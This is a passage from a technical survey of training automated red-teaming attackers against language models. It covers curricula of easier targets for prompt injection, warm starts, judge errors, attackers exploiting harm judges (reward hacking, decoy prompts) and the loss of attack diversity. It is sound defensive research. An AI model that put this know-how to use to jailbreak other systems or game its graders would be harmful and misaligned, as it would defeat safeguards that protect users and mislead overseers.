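In the group without a success, only format affects the advantages, so a penalty of 0.01 would give the same advantages as one of 0.2. In the group with a success, the success affects the advantages much more than format does. Padmakumar and colleagues started from an attacker that already succeeded 34 percent of the time on the kinds of goals it trained on. Wen and colleagues were training against models that blocked nearly everything, so giving format a small weight did little to limit its influence. They eventually gave a reward of 1 only to attacks that were both successful and correctly formatted. This stopped the attacker from writing extremely long or endless prompts, but it doesn't make rewards less rare.

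The equivalent for filtering is to fine-tune on well-formed attempts, whether or not they worked. SEMA's warm-up did this with ten unselected outputs per goal. The warm-up teaches the attacker to write attempts the trainer can test, and the trainer can then start selecting by success.

### Training on an easier target

An attacker that never succeeds against one model may often succeed against another. The simplest plan is to train the attacker against the weaker model first, then against the stronger one. Yin and colleagues show that the choice of weaker model matters a lot. They trained attackers on 180 prompt-injection cases from the AgentDyn benchmark and tested them on the full set of 560. They kept the algorithm and training cases the same and changed only the target model between stages.

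| Targets during training, in order | Tested against | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna only | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| Terra only | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini did well against that model, but it had learned strategies that Luna almost always blocked, so it began the next stage with hardly any reward. The two routes to Luna had the same number of stages, so the number of stages cannot explain their different results. The successful route to Terra did have an extra stage, but a test before the final stage supports the view that the training signal made the difference.

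For that test, the researchers froze each attacker and ran ten attempts on each of the 180 training cases. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano had no successes against Terra in 1,800 attempts. The one also trained on Luna succeeded in 1.9 percent of its attempts, or about 34 times. These successes covered only 6.1 percent of the cases, or about 11, whereas they would have covered about 31 if all cases had been equally easy. After training against Terra, this attacker succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 58.3 percent of the same 180 cases, so what it learned from a few cases evidently carried over to many others.

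Yin and colleagues recommend choosing the most robust available target against which the frozen attacker has any success. Testing the frozen attacker takes far less compute than a failed training stage, but it can miss rare successes. No successes in 1,800 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The attacker that started at zero ended at 0.9 percent, so it must have found some successful attacks during training, but they came too rarely or too late to help much.

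Wen and colleagues avoid a sequence of stages by training on an easy and a robust target at once. They had found that a warm-up on the easy model alone led to overfitting, even though attacks that also worked on the robust model appeared now and then in the middle of training. In joint training, each attack goes to both models, and its reward is

α · (success on the robust target) + (1 − α) · (success on the easy target).

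Their untrained attacker succeeded 25 percent of the time against the easy target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If all goals were equally hard, about 90 percent of their groups of eight would provide a training signal from the start. In their ablation, the reward stayed close to zero throughout when the attacker trained on the robust model alone. With joint training, the reward rose first on the easy model and then on the robust one. Against GPT-4o, an attacker trained only on the easy model had a success rate of 0 percent, while a jointly trained attacker reached 98 percent.

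Joint training also changes what the attacker optimises. With α = 0.5, an attack that works 90 percent of the time on the easy target and never on the robust one has an expected reward of 0.45. An attack that works 30 percent of the time on the easy target and 50 percent on the robust one has an expected reward of 0.40, although developers want the second kind. Raising α once successes on the robust target appear would reduce this bias towards the easy target.

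The method also fails if the two targets differ too much in difficulty. With the same easy Llama model, Yin and colleagues got a success rate of zero against both Luna and Terra. Wen and colleagues added GPT-5-mini as a further training target and reached 72 percent against GPT-5. An attacker trained only on GPT-5-mini and the easy model stayed at zero against GPT-5.

Developers can use easier targets in the same ways when filtering. They can fine-tune on attacks that worked against the easier model and then sample a new pool against the harder one, or they can rank attacks by their success on both models. These prompt-injection studies did not test filtering, so they do not show which algorithm benefits more from a good sequence of targets.

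### Warm starts

Before reinforcement learning begins, a warm start fine-tunes the attacker on attacks that are known to work. These attacks can come from people, other models or an earlier round of filtering, as in the DeepMind study. The fine-tuned attacker only has to succeed sometimes, because raising p from 0.1 to 2 percent already increases the share of informative groups of 16 from 1.6 to 28 percent.

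Developers can also start from an attacker trained on other targets. Yin and colleagues tried this against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, where the untrained attacker succeeded 0.1 percent of the time. An attacker trained against Terra succeeded 14.2 percent of the time, and further training on Muse-Spark-1.2 raised this to 61.9 percent. Bullwinkel and colleagues warm-start the attacker in stages, training it first on single prompts and then on conversations. They let the target learn as well only after these stages, so that it doesn't overwhelm an attacker that is still weak. They also found that removing a model's safety training doesn't automatically make it a good attacker, so a model that is willing to write attacks still needs training in how to write them.

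A warm start biases the attacker towards the tactics in its examples. If they all use one tactic, the attacker gets its early rewards on goals where that tactic works and may never explore others. A KL penalty can reduce or worsen this bias, depending on the reference model. A penalty measured from the warm-started attacker keeps the attacker close to the style of the examples, while one measured from the original model pulls it back towards a state in which it rarely succeeded. Filtering needs no special procedure for a warm start, since the developers just add the known successes to the training set.

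### Resampling and replay

The trainer can replace groups that give no signal by sampling until it has enough informative ones. Tava cites DAPO, a 2025 system for training reasoning models, as an example. At p = 0.042, an informative group takes two tries on average, or 32 attacks. At p = 0.001, it takes 63 tries, or about 1,000 attacks, and filling a batch with 96 informative groups would take nearly 97,000. Resampling avoids very noisy updates based on only one or two informative groups, but it does not find successes any faster per target query.

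The bias depends on what the trainer resamples. If it replaces a failed group with a group for another goal, the batch shifts towards goals of medium difficulty, and goals that always fail drop out. If it keeps trying the same goal, hard goals get almost as much weight as easier ones, much as they do when filtering weights each goal equally. Filtering can have the same effect if it keeps sampling only for goals that have no success yet.

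Replay adds stored successes to new batches. One old success among 15 new failures is enough to give the group a training signal. But GRPO assumes that the current attacker wrote every attack in the group, so an attack it would now write once in a million attempts counts as if the attacker produced it once in 16. PPO's probability ratio can correct for this if the trainer keeps the attack's original probability. If the attack has since become much less likely, however, the correction also removes most of its effect.

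Old attacks can also stop working as the target learns, though perhaps not quickly. Tava found that attacks resembling the previous batch's successes succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than others, and this gap changed little after an update to the target. Retesting a stored attack takes one query and catches many of those that no longer work. Filtering normally replays stored successes. A policy-gradient trainer that replays successes without correcting their probabilities is also partly imitating a stored set, so its update is close to filtering with some recent failures added.

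## When the harm score is wrong or random

When real successes are rare, an attacker may get more credit for the judge's mistakes than for attacks that worked. How much this harms training depends on where the mistakes come from.

A harm score can mislead in three ways. First, the target's answers vary, so a weak attack can draw a harmful answer by luck. The score is then right about the answer but a poor measure of the attack's strength. The other two ways are judge errors, which *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) divides into random and systematic. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is really harmful, as if the judge reached the right verdict and then sometimes flipped it. A systematic error depends on something in the text, such as a word or a format, so a model can learn to trigger it.

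Trying an attack several times reduces the effect of luck in the target's answers. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* does this by averaging the score over several answers. Scoring the same answer several times reduces random judge error, but only if the mistakes vary between scorings. A judge run at temperature 0 will usually repeat its mistake on a given answer, even if its mistakes follow no pattern across answers. Neither kind of repetition reduces systematic error.

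### Random errors in filtered data

Suppose a judge recognises 90 percent of harmful answers (its sensitivity, or recall) and wrongly marks 2 percent of harmless answers as harmful (its false-positive rate). If 100 of 10,000 attacks succeed, the judge accepts 90 of the successes and 198 of the 9,900 failures. Filtering keeps all 288, but only 31 percent of them are real successes, a share known as the judge's precision.

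If the developers score the 288 answers again and keep those with a second positive score, about 81 successes and 4 failures remain, so 95 percent are real. This assumes that the two scores err independently. The benefit depends heavily on how often the attacker succeeds:

| True success rate | Real share after one positive score | Real share after two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 67% |
| 1% | 31% | 95% |
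| 10% | 83% | 99.6% |
| 40% | 97% | 99.9% |

A larger pool doesn't help, because real and false successes grow in proportion. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a similar limit in code generation, where a model resamples until a program passes its tests. False positives limit the result no matter how much computing power is used. Keeping one attack per goal also regularly lets impossible goals into the training set, because a pool of 100 attacks on a goal where nothing works still has an 87 percent chance of containing a false positive.

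Write t for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. The judge gives attack x a positive score with probability f + (t − f)s(x), and by Bayes' rule the kept attacks follow the distribution

w p0(x) + (1 − w) p1(x), where w = f / (f + (t − f)p).

Here p1 is the distribution of attacks that a perfect judge would keep, and p0 is the attacker's output distribution before training. In the example, w is 69 percent, so an attacker fitted exactly to the kept attacks would still write 69 percent of its attacks as it did before training.

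Uniform false positives therefore dilute the training data without favouring any particular bad attack. In the earlier example with weak and strong prompts, one exact round with this judge raises the success rate from 3.9 to 16.2 percent, whereas a perfect judge would raise it to 23.3 percent. Three rounds raise it to 29.7 percent, a rate that takes two rounds with a perfect judge. The damage can be worse with a small pool because the attacker may memorise individual false positives.

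### Random errors in a policy gradient

The same judge gives the attacker an expected score of f + (t − f)J. Since f is a constant, the gradient is

(t − f)∇J.

The expected gradient keeps its direction, and in the example its length is 0.88 times what it would be with a perfect judge. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove this for Dr. GRPO in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. The result requires t, the rate at which the judge accepts successes, to be greater than f, the rate at which it accepts failures. If t were less than f, the attacker would be trained in the wrong direction.

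The first fine-tuning step on filtered samples points in the same direction as a REINFORCE step, so uniform false positives don't change its direction either. They cause problems later, as the attacker fits the whole contaminated set.

Random errors in the harm score increase the variance of policy-gradient estimates. At a 1 percent success rate, the errors nearly triple the variance of the score, from 0.0099 to 0.028. With the mean score as a baseline, an equally reliable gradient estimate takes roughly 3.6 times as many attacks as it would without the errors, compared with about 1.3 times as many at a 40 percent success rate.

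In GRPO, a lone false positive in a group counts as much as a lone real success. On a goal where no attack works, 28 percent of groups of 16 contain at least one false positive. The resulting updates cancel out over many groups, but each one is large. Random error also shifts GRPO's effort towards easier goals, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the observed scores. El Mansouri and colleagues show that the error multiplies the gradient for each goal by (t − f)σ/σ̃, where t and f are the judge's true and false positive rates, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and observed scores. With the example judge, this factor is 0.52 for a goal with a 1 percent success rate and 0.89 for one with a 40 percent rate.

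With a KL penalty, the loss is permanent. Training on the noisy score with penalty β has the same optimum as training on a perfect judge's scores with penalty β/(t − f), and this larger penalty keeps the attacker closer to its starting model. At β = 0.1, the noise lowers the success rate in the two-type example from 20.4 to 18.0 percent. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that GRPO with a fixed penalty also settles at a lower success rate when the scores contain random errors.

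Their remedy is to estimate both error rates on labelled examples, subtract f from every score and divide the result by t − f. They tried it with real reward models on school mathematics, where the largest gain in accuracy was from 52.5 to 59.2 percent. If the error rates are the same for every goal, this correction multiplies all of Dr. GRPO's advantages by the same number. That has the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty, which might have produced the same gain without the correction.

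The effect of random error varies between experiments. In El Mansouri and colleagues' tests with artificial errors, Dr. GRPO lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points of accuracy. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that these runs did not use ratio clipping, which accounts for some of the loss. They also describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent after training with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30 percent were reversed.

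False positives may be the more harmful kind of random error. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO to write Python programs, with errors deliberately added to the checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, when t − f was 0.3, the model solved 16.0 percent of problems if most errors were false negatives and 14.6 percent if most were false positives, compared with 20.8 percent without errors. A likely reason, from the variance calculation, is that false positives add much more noise than false negatives when most attempts fail. A strict judge is therefore a sensible choice early in attacker training, as long as it still accepts enough real successes for the attacker to learn from.

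### Errors that the attacker can learn

When the error is systematic, f differs between attacks, and training favours attacks with a high f. Suppose 1 percent of the attacker's prompts are decoys, which never produce harmful answers, but the judge marks 90 percent of their answers as harmful. Another 10 percent are strong prompts that succeed 30 percent of the time, and the remaining 89 percent are weak prompts that succeed 1 percent of the time. The judge makes no other mistakes, so its overall false-positive rate starts below 1 percent.

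| Training | Share of decoys | Success according to the judge | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| 1 exact filtering round | 18.8% | 35.9% | 19.0% |
| 2 rounds | 47.1% | 58.1% | 15.7% |
| 3 rounds | 73.0% | 73.8% | 8.1% |
| 5 rounds | 96.0% | 87.6% | 1.2% |
| KL-penalised optimum, β = 0.1 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 0.7% |

Real success peaks after one round and then falls below its starting level while the judge's score keeps rising, a pattern known as reward over-optimisation. Each round of filtering triples the ratio of decoys to strong prompts. KL-penalised training at β = 0.1 multiplies that ratio by about 400 if training reaches the optimum. Filtering reaches nearly the same result more slowly, and the developers can inspect the data between rounds.

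Retesting makes this problem worse because decoys pass the retest more reliably than real attacks do. It acts as a second round of filtering, raising the share of decoys in the kept set from 18.8 to 47.1 percent. Averaging many scores has a similar weakness, since it only measures the wrong quantity more precisely.

Egashira and colleagues observed these effects in language models by planting errors in a correct checker for decimal arithmetic. They trained two models with a variant of GRPO. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with the correct checker. When it instead accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent because the model began writing imitation code with made-up results.

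The initial error rate did not predict the damage. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, whether too high or too low. Accepting errors in only one direction let fewer wrong answers through but led to worse results, apparently because the model learned to over- or underestimate. For planted phrases, the outcome depended mainly on how often the model already used the phrase and whether answers containing it tended to be right.

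The judge reads text written by the target, so an attacker can exploit the judge's errors only by getting the target to write something that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. This may not be hard, because target models readily answer harmless requests. A harmless request whose answer looks harmful can be easier to find than an attack that works.

### Over-optimisation in trained attackers

OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* warned in 2024 that an attacker may be rewarded for finding weaknesses in the grader. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this risk in *DiveR-CT* by scoring attacks with both the classifier used in training and one the attacker had never trained against. The attacker trained with plain reinforcement learning had a much lower success rate on the second classifier. The drop was smaller for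 attackers tuned to a more moderate success rate, and those tuned to the lowest rate succeeded more often on the second classifier than on the first.

Two classifiers can disagree for reasons other than over-optimisation, and the second one here came from DaNLP, a project for Danish-language tools. The size of the drop is therefore hard to interpret. But the drop grew with the pressure to succeed, which is better evidence of over-optimisation.

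Wallace and colleagues added two filters to GPT-Red's jailbreak training to prevent this kind of exploitation. The basic score measures how close the target's answer comes to a maximally harmful one, so an attacker could earn a high score by writing the harmful content itself and asking the target only for a superficial change, such as a translation. The first filter rejects these attacks. The second rejects attacks that do not resemble a plausible user conversation.

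### NVIDIA's general-purpose attacker

In a pilot study, Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA saw an attacker exploit its judge, a malware detector that checked only whether the target's answer contained code. They used the detector's output as the reward. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a security script, which often produced code but not necessarily malware. It also sometimes copied an example from its own instructions.

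For the main study, they replaced the detectors with language-model judges during training. They described each goal in a sentence, which the model Qwen3-235B-A22B turned into five yes-or-no questions about the target's answer. The same model generated specific examples of the goal and ways to disguise a request, and the researchers combined these into 36,220 training prompts. They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using either another copy of Qwen3-8B or the target model itself as the judge. Using the target generally worked better.

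The training goals mostly concerned insults, threats, sexual content and other offensive language. The unseen goals were more technical and included malware, terminal control codes and programs that import nonexistent packages. To test the attacker on unseen goals, the researchers used detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. These detectors rely on text patterns and other programmed rules, so the attacker could not benefit simply from having learned the language-model judges' mistakes. Success rates were averaged over goals:

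| Attacker | Training goals, rubric judge | Unseen goals, garak detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 33.9% | 20.9% |
| Best on the validation set, trained against Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 29.4% |
| Trained against Qwen3-8B | – | 37.8% |

The attacker with the best validation result gained 51 points on the training goals but only 8.5 on the unseen ones. Over-optimisation could explain some of the difference, since a larger model judged the training goals with the same kind of rubric used in training. But both the goals and the judge changed, so the experiment cannot separate exploitation of the rubric from poor generalisation to new goals. Success on some unseen goals peaked before training ended, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting to the training goals.

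Some detectors also missed malware in languages they did not cover, such as PowerShell. Others counted an answer as a success when the target had refused the actual request but written related code. On a few unseen goals, both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero because the generated prompts had drifted from what the detector checked for. All results come from single runs.

Padmakumar and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the main study and attribute this to the detailed prompts and varied rubrics. Their explanation is plausible, because a trick that works on one rubric's five questions may fail on another's. But they checked for reward hacking by reading examples, which is more likely to reveal crude tricks than subtle ones. The gain on separately judged goals is stronger evidence that the attacker really improved.

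### How reliable current judges are

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier built for the HarmBench benchmark found 97 percent of the harmful answers, and 83.5 percent of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three small general-purpose models prompted to act as judges found only 6 to 65 percent of the harmful answers, though 81 to 94 percent of the answers they flagged were harmful. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreak conversations, reports a similar contrast. The safety classifier Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe, while a GPT judge had fewer false positives but agreed less with people overall.

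A classifier's precision changes with the attacker's success rate. About 45 percent of the answers in Gao's data were harmful, and his figures imply that the HarmBench classifier has a false-positive rate of about 16 percent. If its error rates stayed the same for an attacker that succeeds 1 percent of the time, only 6 percent of the attacks it labelled successful would have succeeded. The true figure is probably higher, because most failed attacks get plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

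Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which works only if the precision was measured at a similar success rate. The formula (observed rate − f)/(t − f) works regardless of the success rate at which the judge was tested. In the first example, it would correct the judge's reported 2.88 percent to 1 percent. But at such low rates, the result is very sensitive to errors in f. If the developers estimated f as 2.5 percent instead of 2 percent, they would get 0.4 percent.

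*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The study tested four judges against 6,642 human labels of answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. When JailJudge scored answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the probability that it scored a harmful answer above a harmless one ranged from 48 to 64 percent, depending on the attack. The probability was lowest for an attack that used a judge's feedback during its search.

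These answers were unusually difficult because the researchers labelled only those that another judge had already marked as harmful. The results therefore show how well a second judge checks what the first one accepted, which is the case that matters for filtering, rather than how accurate a judge is on all attacks.

Judges can do better on ordinary jailbreak prompts. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people marked 136 of 300 answers as unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150. The totals could be close because errors cancelled out, and the prompts came from a fixed set rather than from an attacker trained against a judge. Training can also make a judge less accurate by changing the text it scores. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that correctly rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent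 from a strong one.

### Re-scoring before fine-tuning

Filtering leaves time to check the successes before training the attacker on them. If a second judge in the decoy example accepts every real success and rejects more than two thirds of the decoys that the first judge accepted, the ratio of decoys to strong prompts falls in every round.

Even this may be difficult if the judges share their mistakes. The first example had 90 real and 198 false successes. If the second judge recognises 90 percent of the real ones but also accepts half of the false ones, the share of real successes rises to only 45 percent instead of 95. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. A second judge of a different type,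 such as a program that checks whether an agent sent the data, is more likely to make different mistakes.

People can look for patterns across attacks as well as check individual answers. They can feasibly review 288 accepted attacks, but not 10,000, and a random sample is often enough. In the decoy example, a random sample of 50 attacks kept after the first round would contain about nine decoys. The developers could then remove similar attacks from the whole set and correct the judge's instructions before the next round.

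If the judge misses successful attacks at random, the attacker only has less data to learn from. If the judge consistently misses one kind of harm, the attacker never learns to elicit that harm. Developers won't find these false negatives by checking only the accepted attacks, so they should also review some of the rejected answers.

Policy-gradient training needs scores before each update, so humans can't review every success, but a second judge can still check the answers that were scored as harmful. Tava used 1,536 attacks per update, so at his early success rate of 4.2 percent, a second judge would have had about 65 answers to check each time. Using a much better judge for occasional updates can also help. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using the correct checker on every tenth step largely eliminated the plateaus, although preventing a collapse required using it on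 every second step. The models usually kept the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct answers. An attacker might likewise learn attacks that cause real harm and also contain whatever the weaker judge wrongly rewards.

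## Why attacks become alike during training

Even with a perfect judge, an attacker rewarded only for success tends to converge on a few ways of asking. Bullwinkel and colleagues first reported this for attackers co-trained with GRPO. In single-prompt training against GPT-4.1, their 14-billion-parameter attacker raised its success rate on held-out goals from 23 to 79 percent. In the samples they read from such an attacker, almost every request was framed as research for a thriller or crime novel.

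Their suspicion that this narrowing weakened the co-trained targets is based on uneven results from two benchmarks. On HarmBench, training reduced the success rate of attacks on the best target from 18.8 to 4.7 percent, level with the rival method AdvGame. On DAN, a set of jailbreaks collected from people, the rate fell only from 39.3 to 24.0 percent, compared with 10.3 percent for AdvGame.

Bullwinkel and colleagues first tried to keep the attacker's word choice random. They gave one attacker a bonus for randomness in its first five tokens, where it chooses its framing. Its randomness per token ended 57 percent higher than that of an attacker trained without the bonus, and its Self-BLEU was 0.30 instead of 0.42. But its success rate was 73 percent instead of 84. It varied its words more but evidently not its strategy, since it still wrapped nearly every request in a fictional or professional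 scenario. A second technique, which rebalances the tokens' contributions to hold randomness steady, left both success and variety almost unchanged.

This experiment had no untrained attacker for comparison, so it does not show how much variety training removed. Tava measured that in two studies in November 2026.

### Three runs that narrowed

In the first study, Tava trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the attacker and Phi-4-mini-instruct as the target. The attacker was rewarded only when an attack succeeded, and the target learned to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answers it had given. To track the attacker's progress, Tava had it write eight attacks for each of 26 goals kept out of training and tested them on the original, untrained target, so a rise in success reflects what the attacker learned.

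He set the test for lost diversity in advance. The spread of attacks within a goal, including its whole 95 percent interval, had to fall below 0.75 of its starting value while first-attempt success rose by at least ten points.

| Run | Spread after 8 updates | After 16 | After 24 | First-attempt success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4% → 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0% → 58% |
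| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0% → 77% |

All three runs met the test at the end of training, and none met it earlier. A second, partly overlapping sample from the same final attackers gave spreads of 0.60 to 0.64 and success rates of 73, 58 and 81 percent. With only 26 goals, a different result on three of them moves the success rate by 12 points. Tava decided to stop training after seeing that the spread had fallen, which makes the formal test somewhat too favourable, but it is hard to attribute a fall of more than a third in every run to that decision.

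In two runs, the spread rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value before falling. A likely reason is that the attackers were switching from one type of attack to another and briefly used both. Before training, 65 percent of the few successful attacks asked for the harmful content in another format, such as a translation or a list, and none used a hypothetical or fictional framing. In the last three updates, 16 percent of successful attacks asked for another format and 63 percent used a hypothetical or fictional framing.

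The runs also ended with different mixes of strategies. In run 1, hypothetical framing made up 79 percent of the final successes, while in run 3 no strategy made up more than 32 percent. Yet attacks in the two runs lost almost the same amount of spread. Attacks can become more alike when the attacker drops all but one strategy, but also when it keeps several and varies its attacks less within each. In one of these runs, the mix of strategies became more balanced over training, while the average distance between attacks with the same goal and strategy fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

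ASR@8 rose from between 15 and 23 percent to 100 percent in every run, even as the attacks became more alike. Developers using these attackers therefore still find a failure for every goal, but they see fewer kinds of failure. By contrast, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports some results in mathematics where GRPO lowers the chance of finding a correct answer in many attempts while raising accuracy on a single attempt.

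### Freezing the target and slowing the attacker

The attacks might narrow because the target keeps learning to resist one attack after another. To test this and other explanations, Tava trained three more attackers from the same random seed. One faced a learning target as before, one faced a frozen target, and one faced a learning target but trained at half the learning rate.

| | Learning target | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
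|---|---|---|---|
| Spread after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Spread after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Attack success after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attack success after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |
| Attacks with the most common opening, updates 21–24 | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |

The attacker with the frozen target narrowed sooner, and the first two attackers ended close together. Narrowing therefore does not require the target to be learning, and a learning target seems, if anything, to delay it.

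The length of the delay is uncertain because each condition had only one run. The first two runs had identical settings until the target's first update, yet their spreads already differed by 0.16 by then. The frozen-target run also began with two abnormally large updates, which may have given it a head start. The run with a learning target narrowed unusually slowly. After 12 updates, the three runs of the first study had spreads of 0.70 to 0.76, closer to that of the frozen-target run than the learning-target run's spread was. The target's updates were also small, at about 12 gradient steps each, and a target that learned faster could have a different effect.

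Halving the learning rate slowed the loss of spread, but it also slowed the attacker's progress. Tava therefore compared the runs at stages where 40 to 60 percent of attacks succeeded. The slower attacker had a spread of 0.71 to 0.75, while the full-rate attacker had 0.87 to 0.93 with a learning target and 0.64 to 0.68 with a frozen one. These averages come from one to four checkpoints each, but they don't suggest that a lower learning rate preserves more variety at a given level of success.

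Tava could also rule out the cap of 512 attacks per update as the cause, because the attacks his trainer picked at random were as varied as the full set they came from.

### Successful attacks are less varied from the start

Among attacks that the untrained attacker wrote, successful ones were on average more alike than valid attacks as a whole. For each goal with at least two successes, Tava divided the average distance between successful attacks by the average distance between all valid attacks. This ratio stayed between about 0.70 and 0.93 throughout the three new runs and was below 1 at all 72 updates in the three earlier runs.

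The attacks for the first update come from the attacker before any training, so training cannot have created the initial gap. Having fewer successes than attacks does not explain the gap either, since an average over pairs does not shrink just because a set is smaller. The early figures are noisy, though. In one run, only 15 of the 96 training goals had two or more successes at the first update, compared with 89 at the last. The 72 comparisons are also not independent, because each attacker develops from the one before.

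Some approaches work better on a given target, so successful attacks cluster around them. The judge could also cause some of the clustering. Tava used a single classifier as its judge, and no people checked the verdicts. If that classifier too often marks answers to fictional requests as harmful, part of the shift towards hypothetical framing comes from over-optimisation of the judge. Scoring the same attacks with a second judge and trying them on a second target would help separate these explanations.

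### How training enlarges a small advantage

The clearest example of attacks becoming alike is their opening words. Tava recorded the first four words of every attack. Against a target that was learning, the most common opening appeared in 7 to 16 percent of attacks around updates 7 to 11 and in more than 80 percent by the end. This opening was never much more successful than the alternatives. Late in training, attacks that used it succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the others.

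An attack that works half the time is valuable to developers, but GRPO compares it with the rest of its group. The effect is easy to calculate for a large group with roughly the shares and success rates that Tava observed:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks with the opening | 15% | 85% |
| Success with and without the opening | 35%, 21% | 62%, 52% |
| Average advantage with the opening | +0.28 | +0.03 |
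| Average advantage without it | −0.05 | −0.17 |

At first, training mainly raises the probability of attacks with the opening. Once these attacks dominate, they set the group's average, and training mainly lowers the probability of other attacks. Tava found the same sequence, measuring average advantages of +0.07 to +0.28 for attacks with the opening over updates 9 to 14, and −0.12 to −0.18 for the others over updates 17 to 21.

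He did not measure whether each update made particular attacks more likely, so the last step in the explanation is untested. In the three earlier runs, strategies that were overrepresented among the successes did not reliably gain share in the next update, with correlations from −0.01 to 0.15. The correlations were higher in the three new runs, from 0.30 to 0.65.

A mathematical result by Cui and colleagues, which *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* cites, makes the mechanism more general. Suppose the attacker chooses among a fixed list of prompts and has a separate adjustable weight for each. After a small policy-gradient step of size η, the change in the entropy of its choices is approximately

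−η Cov( log π(x), π(x)A(x) ),

where π(x) is the probability of prompt x, A(x) is its advantage, and Cov is the covariance over the attacker's own choices. Entropy falls when the prompts that the attacker already favours also do better than average. It can rise when the favoured prompts do worse, which fits the early increase in spread in two of Tava's runs. *ENVS* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, points out that the contractions compound, because each update draws its samples from a distribution that the previous update has already narrowed.

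The factor π(x) inside the covariance favors prompts that the attacker already writes often, even when they succeed no more often than others. For example, suppose an attacker writes prompt A 60 percent of the time, B 10 percent and C 30 percent. A and B each succeed half the time, and C never does. The expected policy-gradient step raises A's weight six times as fast as B's, although they are equally good, because the attacker writes A six times as often. By the time C has fallen to 1 percent of the output, A makes up 96 percent and B only 3 percent. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes how fast the proportions shift but not the path they follow. An exact round of filtering, by contrast, removes C at once and leaves A and B at their original ratio of six to one.

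Language models share weights between similar texts, so the effect will be less clear-cut in practice. A KL penalty also counteracts the effect, because equally successful prompts keep their original probability ratio at the penalised optimum. But Bullwinkel and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.1, 20 times Tava's, and their attacker's attacks still became more alike.

### What this implies for filtering

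Neither of Tava's studies trained an attacker by filtering, so what follows is an inference from his results. Fine-tuning on successful attacks teaches the attacker to reproduce their distribution, including its lack of variety. *ENVS* states more generally that supervised training raises or lowers a model's entropy to match that of its training data. The successful attacks in the first three updates of Tava's earlier runs had between 73 and 87 percent of the spread of all attacks. One exact round of filtering at that stage would therefore have left the attacker with about that much spread on the goals where it had successes. The 2022 DeepMind study is consistent with this, since its attacker's questions became somewhat more repetitive after one round.

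A second round would select from the narrower pool. If the successes always had 80 percent of the pool's spread, two exact rounds would leave 64 percent of the original spread and three would leave 51 percent. GRPO took 24 updates to lose a similar amount, presumably because each update moves the attacker only part of the way towards its successful attacks. The 80 percent figure may change between rounds, and fine-tuning on a small set can also produce new variations or memorised copies.

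Repeated filtering can preserve more than one attack. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* proves that the process converges to the starting distribution restricted to its highest-scoring outputs, as long as the starting model gives them some probability. If many different attacks tied for the highest success rate, all of them would survive. However, exact ties are unlikely, and a finite pool can lose good attacks by chance.

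Evidence from training on math problems suggests that training on successes alone reduces randomness especially fast. Xiong and colleagues saw this when they compared filtering with GRPO. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that entropy collapsed quickly when models trained only on correct answers and stayed high when they trained only on wrong ones. Training on failures can preserve variety when they come from the dominant approach, because each one makes that approach less likely. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) finds that, in a simplified model of reasoning, rejection-sampling (RAFT) and policy-gradient (PPO) updates both make easy steps more likely relative to hard ones.

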